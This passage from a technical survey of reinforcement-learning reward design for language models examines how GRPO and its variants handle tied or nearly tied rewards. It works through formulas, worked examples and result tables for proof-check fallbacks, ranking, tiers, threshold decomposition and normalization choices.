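With a split of seven to one or six to two, only the penalty separates the rewards, so its size cancels and ResZero becomes the exact reverse of the majority-vote fallback. With a split of four, three and one, ResZero barely affects the majority. It promotes the second most common answer and strongly discourages the least common one, although the checker has tested neither. A lone answer therefore gets the largest possible advantage in a seven-to-one split but a large negative advantage in a four-three-one split.

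Whether to push against an unproved majority depends on how often that majority is wrong. On the training set, the checker accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. If 70% of majority answers are correct, these rates imply that about 31% of the rejected ones are also correct. ResZero would push the model away from the right answer in those groups. This is likely to be worse on hard competition problems, because translation succeeded on 95% of problems in MATH-500 but only 67% in AIME 2025.

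The next table gives the average score on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof check, majority-vote fallback | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof check, random fallback | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof check, zero fallback | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check, ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
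| Majority vote, no proof check | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

ResZero scored highest among the fallbacks on all three models and came close to training on reference answers. However, the table also shows that scores can differ substantially even when the reward is the same. The majority-vote fallback gives 1 to rollouts that match the majority whether or not the checker finds a proof, so its reward is identical to that of plain majority voting, yet the two methods' scores differ by 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to reinforcing answers after a failed check, but plain majority voting reinforces the same answers, so the gap must come from variation between runs or some other difference in the setup.

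ResZero beats the zero fallback by only 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points, so these results don't establish that it is better than giving the group no learning signal. The random fallback, which rewards a randomly chosen answer, scored 2.8 to 6.2 points below the zero fallback on all three models, which supports the view that an arbitrary distinction is worse than a tie.

Proof checking also takes time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step when every answer was new. Saved verdicts reduce the added time later in training, when the same answers recur.

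### Separate rewards for each line of reasoning

A verifier can also score parts of an answer, which helps when the final answers tie but the reasoning differs. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to logic problems in which a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. Before giving its final answer, the model argues that the statement is true, then that it is false, and then that the premises don't settle it. The first two arguments each include a Lean proof.

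The whole response earns a reward for the correct answer and format. Each line of reasoning, or path, earns another for reaching the right judgment, agreeing with the final answer and, for the first two paths, having a valid proof. VeriLogic normalizes each of these rewards separately within the group. A token in path $r$ of response $i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i^{\text{response}} + \lambda A_{i,r}^{\text{path}}$$

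where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the path reward. If all the final answers are correct but only some of the proofs are valid, the proofs still provide a training signal. If the premises are consistent and the statement is true, though, no valid proof that it is false exists, so proof validity can separate responses on only one path.

The researchers tested where the path rewards should go, using Qwen3-8B and 1,700 problems from six datasets.

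| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.00% |
| Random rewards | 91.94% |
| Answer and format reward only | 92.70% |
| With path rewards, each on its own path | 93.67% |
| With path rewards on the whole response | 90.76% |
| With path rewards on random stretches of text | 86.86% |
| With path rewards for "true" and "false" swapped | 72.75% |

Path rewards added about one percentage point when each was applied to its own path. Applying the same scores to the wrong text made the model worse than training without them, which is the clearest evidence here that extra distinctions in the reward must match the text being judged. The small gains warrant caution because random rewards, which almost never tie and contain no information, still produced a gain of 1.94 points, compared with 2.70 for ordinary GRPO. The full VeriLogic system reached 96.53%, but that figure includes up to three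 rounds of proof repair at test time.

### Ties created by adding rewards

Combining several rewards can hide distinctions that each one makes, as in the earlier example of summed accuracy and format rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes another loss of information, which appears when comparing groups. In a group of two with total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, using the G − 1 divisor for the standard deviation. It gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer earns both rewards in that group and only one in the first.

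Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. It then normalizes the sums over the whole batch, which keeps their scale stable as the number of rewards grows. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

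GDPO can also break ties within a group. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one fails both checks. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 each. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones 0.42, because correctness is rarer in this group. If good formatting were rarer, a wrong answer in the right format would get a higher advantage than a correct answer in the wrong format. GDPO therefore ranks tied answers by how rare their successes are, which matches their quality only when the rarer success is the more important one.

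Some complete ties remain under GDPO. Suppose three answers have correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0 and format scores of 0, 0 and 1, so that each totals 1. Correctness contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 to their advantages, and format contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so with equal weights the sum is zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues use this example but mistakenly state that GDPO gives the answers nonzero advantages.

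The researchers tested GDPO on tool use, where the model has to call software functions correctly, and on mathematics with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use accuracy, 1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Correct tool-use format, 1.5B | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool-use accuracy, 3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| AIME accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
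| AIME accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME accuracy, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row of the table. The tool-use figures are averages of five runs, which makes them more reliable than most comparisons in this area. On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. On programming problems with three rewards, programs from models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those from the GDPO models crashed less often on all four test sets.

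These gains may not come from finer distinctions. In the tool-use task, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so normalizing them separately gives format much more weight than it had in the sum. GDPO also normalizes over the batch, and training sometimes failed without this step. A GRPO run with rescaled rewards and the same batch normalization would show how much the separate normalization contributes.

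Near-ties are also a problem for separate normalization, because it enlarges small differences in one reward even when the other rewards vary. Suppose a style score is 0.80 for seven answers and 0.81 for the eighth. GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, so that gap hardly matters when correctness varies. GDPO normalizes style separately, which gives the eighth answer a normalized style score of 2.65 in every such group.

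GDPO handles the weight of a side reward better than GRPO when the main scores tie. It applies the weight after normalizing, so a weight of 0.1 reduces the style advantage to 0.265. In GRPO, normalizing cancels the weight and the advantage is 2.65. However, GDPO still gives a gap of 0.01 in the style reward the same advantage as a gap of 1. A trainer can address this by applying a minimum spread to each reward separately instead of to the total.

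## Ranking answers when some are tied

Even with a finer score, GRPO is sensitive to near-ties, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a small gap between scores count as much as a large one. A trainer can instead ignore the sizes of the gaps and use only the order of the answers. This requires a rule for ties, and a poor rule arbitrarily favors one tied answer over another.

### When ranking changes the update

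Replacing right-or-wrong rewards with midranks leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, as does any other score that gives all correct answers one value and all wrong answers a lower one. Such a score is the right-or-wrong reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the multiplier. Without the division, midranks multiply every advantage by $G/2$, which has the same effect on the reward gradient as a higher learning rate.

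Ranking can therefore change a normalized update only if the group has at least three reward levels or if the ranking uses new information, such as a judge's comparison of two correct answers. With three levels, ranking can change the spacing between them. If eight answers score 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8, GRPO gives the 3 an advantage of −2.53, each 7 gets 0 and each 8 gets 0.63. Replacing the scores with midranks changes these advantages to −1.67, −0.72 and 0.96. This gives the lowest score less weight, which helps if the judge made a mistake but hurts if the answer really was terrible.

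### What a strict order does to equal answers

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), the method that Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) propose in *GOPO*, replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ones:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's rank, from 1 for the best to $G$ for the worst. The method is for learned reward models, which train on pairs of answers and so tend to be more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is.

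Every answer gets a different rank, even if its reward equals another's. In a group of eight with three correct answers, the correct answers get advantages of 2, 1.43 and 0.86, and the wrong ones get 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. One wrong answer therefore gets a positive advantage for an irrelevant reason, such as its position in a list. If all eight tie, the advantages still run from 2 to −2. If the order is arbitrary, each answer's advantage averages out to zero, but the mean squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for a mixed group under GRPO. A group that should contribute nothing to the update therefore adds more noise than an ordinary group. Using midranks in the same formula would give 1.43 to each correct answer and −0.86 to each wrong one, and zero to every answer in a complete tie.

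Exact ties are rare with a real-valued reward model, but near-ties are common. Eight summaries whose scores are within 0.01 of each other still get advantages from −2 to 2. Choi and colleagues intend this amplification because they assume that even small score differences rank the answers correctly.

In experiments on summarization and chat with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward at an earlier step. The answers from that earlier checkpoint were similar in quality to those of the final GRPO model, with a language-model judge preferring GOPO's 52% of the time. Some of the speedup may come from GOPO's larger advantages, which also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. A GRPO run with advantages multiplied by 1.31 would match the average size of GOPO's advantages and help isolate the effect of ranking.

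Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR) breaks ties with additional criteria. In *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), the trainer sorts answers by correctness, then sorts the correct ones by length in bins of 2,048 tokens, and uses a learned ranking model to order answers that remain level. For tasks with a verifier, the reward is

$$r_i = s_i + \tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho_i}-1\right)$$

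where $s_i$ is the right-or-wrong score, $\rho_{\max}$ is the lowest-placed rank and $\tau$ is 0.1. The bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer above a correct one. In an all-correct group, however, nothing else varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\tau$ and gives advantages from 1.12 to −1.58 in a group of eight.

RLRR then clips the advantages so that a correct answer's advantage cannot fall below −0.001 and a wrong answer's cannot rise above 0.001. When every answer in a group is correct, the update reinforces the highest-ranked answers and barely discourages the rest. When every answer is wrong, the update discourages the lowest-ranked answers and barely reinforces even a well-written answer that ranks first.

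*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks agent runs with a knockout tournament. The trainer first compares every run with one reference run, in which the model always chose its most probable token, and uses the results to seed the bracket. A run's rank depends on the round in which it loses, and average scores from earlier matches break ties between runs that lose in the same round. After normalization, the winner in a group of eight always gets 1.53 and the last-placed run −1.53, however close the matches were.

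| Test | GRPO | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| Eight math benchmarks, 1.5B model, RLRR | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Two logic benchmarks, 1.5B model, RLRR | 12.5% | 24.8% |
| Eight math benchmarks, 8B model, RLRR | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Travel planning, 8B model, ArenaRL | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, 8B model, ArenaRL | 25.2% | 64.3% |

The ArenaRL figures are win rates against answers from stronger proprietary models. These gains combine the effect of ranking with the effect of new information. Niu and colleagues separated the two effects in a writing experiment. Converting one reward model's scores to ranks raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6, and converting another's raised it from 73.1 to 74.7. Replacing the reward model with one trained to compare several answers at once raised it to 81.3, so better comparisons mattered much more than the conversion to ranks.

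The ArenaRL comparison has a similar complication, because its judge read the agents' reasoning and tool calls, whereas the judge for the GRPO baseline scored only the final answers. Within ArenaRL, the win rate also varied with the type of tournament. With groups of eight, comparing every pair took 28 comparisons and gave a win rate of 32.9% on travel planning. The seeded knockout took 14 comparisons and gave 32.5%, and comparing each run only with the reference took seven and gave 27.8%.

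### Tiers that leave ties in place

A judge can also put answers of similar quality in the same tier. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, apply this to questions about images, where a model may reach the correct answer through reasoning that contradicts it. One call to the judge ranks all the correct answers in a group. If $K$ answers are correct, $b_i$ of them rank below answer $i$ and $c_i$ others share its tier, its score is

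$$q_i = \frac{b_i+\tfrac12 c_i}{K-1}$$

Suppose the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. A beats three answers and scores 3/3 = 1. B and C each beat one answer and tie with one, so they score 1.5/3 = 0.5. D beats none and scores 0. The mean is 0.5, so centering gives 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

These scores are rescaled midranks, with $q_i = (K - r_i)/(K-1)$, where $r_i$ is the midrank of answer $i$. Their mean is always one half. If the judge puts every answer in one tier, each scores one half and has a centered score of zero, so the judge can leave all the answers tied without favoring any of them.

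The trainer adds the centered score to the verifier's reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the other four answers in the group are wrong, A gets a reward of 1.5, B and C get 1 each, D gets 0.5, and the wrong answers get 0. GRPO then gives A an advantage of 1.79, B and C 0.89 each, D 0, and each wrong answer −0.89. The model therefore learns nothing directly from D, which is correct but has the weakest reasoning of the four correct answers.

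If all eight answers are correct and the judge puts one in a lower tier, that answer still gets an advantage of −2.65, as if it had been wrong. Allowing ties avoids arbitrary preferences but doesn't limit the weight of the preferences the judge does express.

Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on five benchmarks. They also measured a stricter accuracy, in which a correct answer counts only if its reasoning is consistent.

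| Training | Accuracy | Stricter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| With a separate judge score for each answer | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| With tiers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Judging the reasoning raised stricter accuracy by 4.9 points over the right-or-wrong reward, and using tiers instead of separate scores added another 2.4. How the tiers were converted to rewards mattered less, with four versions scoring between 53.2% and 54.7%.

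The researchers also repeated the judging four times on the same answers, and the rewards varied 37.6% less with tiers than with separate scores. This probably overstates the gain in consistency. The tier method always gives wrong answers a ranking reward of zero, which lowers its average variance, whereas the separate scores cover every answer.

### A model that gives ties a probability

When a judge compares answers in pairs, the trainer needs a way to turn wins and losses into one strength per answer. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, assigns each answer a strength $s_i$ and sets

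$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

The chances of winning and losing add up to one, which leaves no room for a tie. An extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 adds a parameter $\nu > 1$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}{(e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j})(\nu e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})}$$

With $\nu = 2$, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If $e^{s_i}$ is four times $e^{s_j}$, answer $i$ wins 67% of the time, loses 11% and ties 22%. Bradley–Terry would give it an 80% chance of winning. A tie is most likely between equal answers, so an observed tie moves their estimated strengths closer together. A larger $\nu$ represents a judge that needs a bigger difference before choosing a winner.

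*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used this model for training in an experiment with moral arguments. A Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma and judged all 28 pairs itself, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the trainer recorded a tie. The trainer then estimated each argument's strength, using a prior that stops an undefeated argument's strength from growing without limit. It subtracted a length penalty and the average reward of the other arguments from each strength, and did not divide by the standard deviation.

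When every comparison in a tournament is a tie, all the arguments get equal strengths, but the group can still provide a training signal because the length penalty varies with argument length. The penalty is 0.3 times the number of standard deviations by which an argument's length differs from the group average. Because it is measured in standard deviations, the penalty is the same size whether the lengths differ by ten words or several hundred.

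A reversed preference also doesn't reliably mean that two answers are equally good. On pairs of human-written arguments, the judge reversed itself 35.1% of the time when people had little preference, and 22.7% of the time when they strongly preferred one. Recording reversals on the second kind of pair as ties makes the arguments' estimated strengths closer, even though people can easily tell the arguments apart.

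After training, swapping the order of the options reversed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. These results show that a model can learn to satisfy its own judge without getting better at judging. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not compare Rao–Kupper with another treatment of ties, so we can't tell from the results whether the tie parameter helped.

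### How consistent a judge's scores are

Judges that score answers one at a time are inconsistent too. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, took 1,000 prompts, generated eight responses to each and had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model score every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured agreement among the 16 scorings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

$$W = \frac{12}{n^2-1}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar R_i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2$$

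where $n$ is the number of responses and $\bar R_i$ is the average rank of response $i$. $W$ is 1 if every scoring gives the same strict order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.614. Without ties, that corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.59 between two scorings.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a $W$ of at least 0.9. Eight responses from one model may be so close in quality that even a careful judge would order them inconsistently. Ties also lower $W$ unless the formula corrects for them. If all 16 scorings tie the same four responses at the top and the other four at the bottom, the formula above gives 0.76 despite perfect agreement. A ten-point scale produces many ties, and the paper does not mention a correction.

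The spread of scores given to the same response is more direct evidence of noise. The standard deviation for a single response reached about 4.5 points, which is possible only with scores near both ends of the scale. The judge's instructions may explain such swings. A response that breaks any of five basic requirements must get the lowest score, so the same response can get both a 9 and a 1 if the judge's verdict on one requirement changes.

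### Splitting a score into thresholds

To reduce the effect of such noise, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO) replaces a score from 1 to 10 with ten yes-or-no tests: whether the score is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. It applies GRPO's normalization to each test and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{\mathbf 1[r_i\ge k]-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of test $k$ within the group, and $w_k$ is an optional weight. The formula applies GDPO's separate normalization to thresholds of one score. Equal scores always get equal advantages, and tests that all answers pass or all answers fail contribute nothing. With right-or-wrong rewards, unweighted ODRPO is the same as GRPO.

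For the earlier scores of 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8, only the thresholds from 4 to 8 affect the advantages, because all the answers pass at 3 and none passes at 9. At each threshold from 4 to 7, seven answers pass and get 0.378, while the one that fails gets −2.646. At 8, four answers pass and get 1, and four fail and get −1. Summed over the thresholds, the answer that scored 3 gets 4 × (−2.646) − 1 = −11.58, each 7 gets 4 × 0.378 − 1 = 0.51, and each 8 gets 4 × 0.378 + 1 = 2.51.

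Patel and colleagues also weight the thresholds. Their Gini weights, $\sqrt k\,(0.1+4\mu_k(1-\mu_k))$, favor high thresholds and those that split the group evenly. Their Gini-Median weights are the same, except that the $4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$ term is reduced for thresholds below the group's median score. The table uses a median of 7.5 and shows the advantages before ODRPO rescales them over the batch.

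| Method | Score of 3 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Low score's share of squared advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.53 | 0 | 0.63 | 80% |
| GRPO on midranks | −1.67 | −0.72 | 0.96 | 35% |
| ODRPO, unweighted | −11.58 | 0.51 | 2.51 | 84% |
| ODRPO, Gini | −16.38 | −1.22 | 5.01 | 72% |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | −10.45 | −2.06 | 4.16 | 57% |

Suppose the 3 is a mistake and the answer deserved a 7. With the right score, GRPO and unweighted ODRPO would both give −1 to each 7 and 1 to each 8, a gap of 2. The mistake shrinks GRPO's gap to 0.63. ODRPO isolates the error in the sense that its gap stays at 2, because the same four answers pass the threshold at 8.

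However, the misjudged answer gains influence, as its share of the squared advantages rises from 80% to 84% without weights. Its group also gains influence, with a root-mean-square advantage of 4.5, compared with 1 in a group split evenly between 7s and 8s. Batch rescaling divides the advantages in both groups by the same number, so the group with the mistake keeps its extra influence. The two weighting schemes reduce the low score's share, but midranks reduce it further.

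The extra weight arises because ODRPO distinguishes small gaps from large ones, which also helps with near-ties. Both methods give a lone 7 among seven 8s −2.65. For a lone 3 among seven 8s, GRPO still gives −2.65, while unweighted ODRPO gives five times that. This distinction is useful when large gaps are real, but harmful when they come from the judge's errors.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on factual accuracy with a supplied document, win rate against the untrained model in open-ended answers, and instruction following.

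| Training | Factual accuracy | Win rate | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.0% | 56.9% | 64.8% | 46.9% |
| ODRPO, unweighted | 19.3% | 59.3% | 64.7% | 47.8% |
| ODRPO, Gini | 20.1% | 57.1% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | 20.0% | 58.1% | 66.1% | 48.1% |

The improvements over GRPO are about one point or less on average, and the unweighted version did better than the Gini version. With Qwen3-4B, Gini-Median raised the mean from 44.2% to 44.9%. The paper's largest relative gain is 14.8% in factual accuracy, from 14.2% to 16.3%, but the baseline is MaxRL, which divides centered rewards by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. The improved score is still below plain GRPO's.

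The comparison with repeated judging has the same weakness. ODRPO with MaxRL's normalization achieved win rates of 56.9% and 57.2% using one score per answer, while MaxRL reached at most 54.6%, even when it used the most common of up to 32 scores. But GRPO also achieved 56.9% with one score, so these results don't show that ODRPO can replace repeated judging.

ODRPO also has a theoretical advantage. Patel and colleagues prove that once there are three reward levels, GRPO's expected update need not follow the gradient of any single objective. In large groups, unweighted ODRPO does follow the gradient of a single objective. That objective is the arcsine objective from the right-or-wrong case, summed over thresholds, with the chance of reaching each threshold in place of the solve rate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Gini-Median weights and batch rescaling break this guarantee, so the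 guarantee does not cover the best-performing version.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

If a trainer knows how uncertain each score is, it can reduce the weight of unreliable comparisons. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, give each answer an interval of plausible rewards. They compare the judge's estimates with known rewards on a small labeled set and make the intervals wide enough to contain the true reward at a chosen rate. As training changes the model's answers, they reweight the labeled examples to match. If answer $i$'s interval has midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$, its advantage is

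$$A_i = \frac1G\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly uncertainty reduces a comparison's weight. If every interval has zero width, this becomes the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation.

In the paper's example, the first answer has an interval from 0.30 to 1.00, the second from 0.50 to 0.56 and the third from 0.40 to 0.46. The midpoints are 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The mean is 0.537, so the midpoints alone would give the second answer a slightly negative advantage of −0.007. With $\lambda$ = 1, comparisons with the uncertain first answer have a weight of 0.72, and the comparison between the second and third has a weight of 0.94. The second answer's advantage becomes

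$$\frac{0.725\times(-0.12)+0.943\times 0.10}{3} = 0.0025$$

The second answer's advantage changes sign because its loss to an uncertain answer counts for less than its win over a well-measured one. Scaling an answer's whole advantage by its uncertainty could not change the sign.

Range-GRPO ranks every pair of answers with different midpoints, even when their intervals overlap completely. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no half-width exceeds 0.5, and with $\lambda$ = 1 every comparison keeps at least half its weight. Small differences stay small mainly because the method does not divide by the standard deviation. Lee and colleagues report a relative gain in average accuracy of 5.2% over the best competing method on familiar reasoning benchmarks and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. The method needs labeled examples, so it does not help when no trusted rewards exist.

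### Leaving pairs unordered

Some pairs of answers have no correct order, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose three programs face three tests. The first passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first program is better than the third because it passes every test the third passes and one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. The second program passes test three, which the other two fail, but fails test one, which they both pass, so the results alone do not place it above or below either.

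Treating such a pair as tied would be a mistake, because if the second program tied with both the first and the third, those two would also have to tie, but the first is clearly better. Rewarding the share of tests passed puts the first program above the second, which assumes that all tests matter equally. Rewarding only programs that pass every test gives the whole group the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

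*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) presents Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which uses only the comparisons that dominance supports. Each answer's score is $s_i = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which rises as the answer becomes more likely relative to the reference model. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, gives each ranking a probability by filling the places from first to last, choosing each answer from those left with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons and trains the policy to raise the total.

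In the example, three of the six possible rankings put the first program above the third. Their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

The second program's score cancels out, so the update doesn't directly promote or discourage it. A tie under the Rao–Kupper model would instead pull its strength toward the others'.

Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on two sets of programming problems, MBPP and APPS, and on prompts with up to five instructions. The table shows how often an answer met every requirement.

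| Training | MBPP, 0.6B | MBPP, 4B | APPS, 1.5B | Instructions, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all tests or nothing | 41.5% | 66.5% | 23.6% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, share of tests passed | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% | 57.1% |
| Separate loss for each dominated pair | 39.7% | 66.3% | 21.7% | 61.0% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% | 61.3% |

All figures except those for APPS are averages of three runs. On instruction following, a separate loss for each pair does nearly as well as POLPO, so most of the gain comes from using dominance. On code, dominance was not enough by itself. Using the same comparisons in GRPO's update gave 40.5% and 66.2% on MBPP, below ordinary GRPO.

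A small synthetic task shows how training on the pass rate can miss a rare case. The model had to assemble a program that labels numbers divisible by 3, by 11 or by both, with one test for each number from 1 to 60. After about 150,000 sampled programs, the model trained on the pass rate passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the only one of these numbers divisible by both. With POLPO, the chance was 99%. Passing that test adds little to the pass rate, but under dominance a program ranks higher whenever it gains that test without losing another.

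POLPO provides no training signal when no answer dominates another, and this becomes more likely as the number of tests grows. If each answer passes each test independently half the time, the chance that one of two answers dominates the other is $2(0.75^K-0.5^K)$ for $K$ tests, which is 59% with three tests, 11% with ten and 0.6% with 20. Real tests usually overlap, since a program that handles a hard case often handles the easy ones, so dominance should be more common than this. With dozens of unrelated requirements, most pairs could still be unordered.

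## Deciding whether to divide by the group's spread

Finer scores and rankings change the rewards. A trainer can also leave the rewards alone and remove or replace GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, usually by editing one line of code. This is the most direct remedy for near-ties, but the division also affects how much each prompt counts in training, which is the main argument for keeping it.

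### Four divisors compared

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the group's spread. They object that the division gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Verma adds that evenly split questions carry more information. The extra weight is only relative, though, since a question with a single right answer still gets less weight than an evenly split one.

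Dr. GRPO also stops averaging each answer's loss over its length. With that averaging, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. The main benefit Liu, Chen and colleagues report is shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. This probably comes from removing the length averaging, so it is weak evidence on whether to divide by the group's spread.

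Reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch. Batch-wide normalization divides all centered rewards by $\sigma_B$, their standard deviation across all groups. MaxRL, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divides them by the group's mean reward and sets the advantages to zero if no answer in the group is correct.

The table shows the multiplier on the whole group's update for groups of eight, assuming that $\sigma_B$ is 0.4.

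| Divisor | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct | One 0.01, seven 0s | One 0.99, seven 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ (GRPO) | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $\sigma_B$ (batch-wide) | 0.273 | 0.625 | 0.273 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| $\mu$ (MaxRL) | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.001 |

Dr. GRPO and batch-wide normalization both keep advantages small when a group's rewards are nearly tied. MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward, does so only when the rewards are high. If seven answers score 0 and an eighth earns a bonus of 0.01, the mean is 0.00125, and the eighth answer gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. A small side reward could therefore do more harm in all-wrong groups under MaxRL than under GRPO.

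None of these divisors helps with silent groups, because every centered reward in them is already zero. Code that divides by a batch-wide spread can accidentally give every answer in a silent group the same small advantage if it also subtracts the batch's average advantage. That average is zero when all answers are weighted equally, but usually isn't when longer answers are weighted more.

Silent groups also lower $\sigma_B$, since their zeros count toward it. If 43% of groups are silent, $\sigma_B$ falls to 75% of its value for the mixed groups alone, and the mixed groups' advantages grow by about a third. If every answer in the batch is wrong, a tiny side reward determines $\sigma_B$ and the near-tie problem returns.

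### Subtracting the mean and leaving one out

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with $b_i$, the average reward of the other answers in its group. The group's total reward is $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

$$r_i-\mu = r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

For example, if three of eight answers are correct, the average reward of the other seven is 2/7 for each correct answer. Its leave-one-out advantage is therefore 0.714, which is 8/7 of the 0.625 that Dr. GRPO gives it. This factor is the same for every answer in every group of eight, so it has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derive the same equivalence. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that dividing the leave-one-out advantages by their own standard deviation cancels the factor and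 gives exactly GRPO's advantages.

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), replacing GRPO with RLOO improved a research agent, but replacing it with Dr. GRPO brought no clear gain. RLOO and Dr. GRPO compute the same advantages up to a constant factor, so dropping the division cannot explain RLOO's lead. The paper attributes the lead to RLOO's use of fresh samples from the current model for every update.

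### Blending in past rewards

Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, change both the baseline and the divisor. Their method groups prompts into clusters by meaning and keeps a running mean $\mu_h$ and variance $v_h$ of the rewards in each cluster. It then computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-b}{s+\delta}, \qquad b=w\mu_h+(1-w)\mu, \qquad s=\sqrt{w v_h+(1-w)\sigma^2}$$

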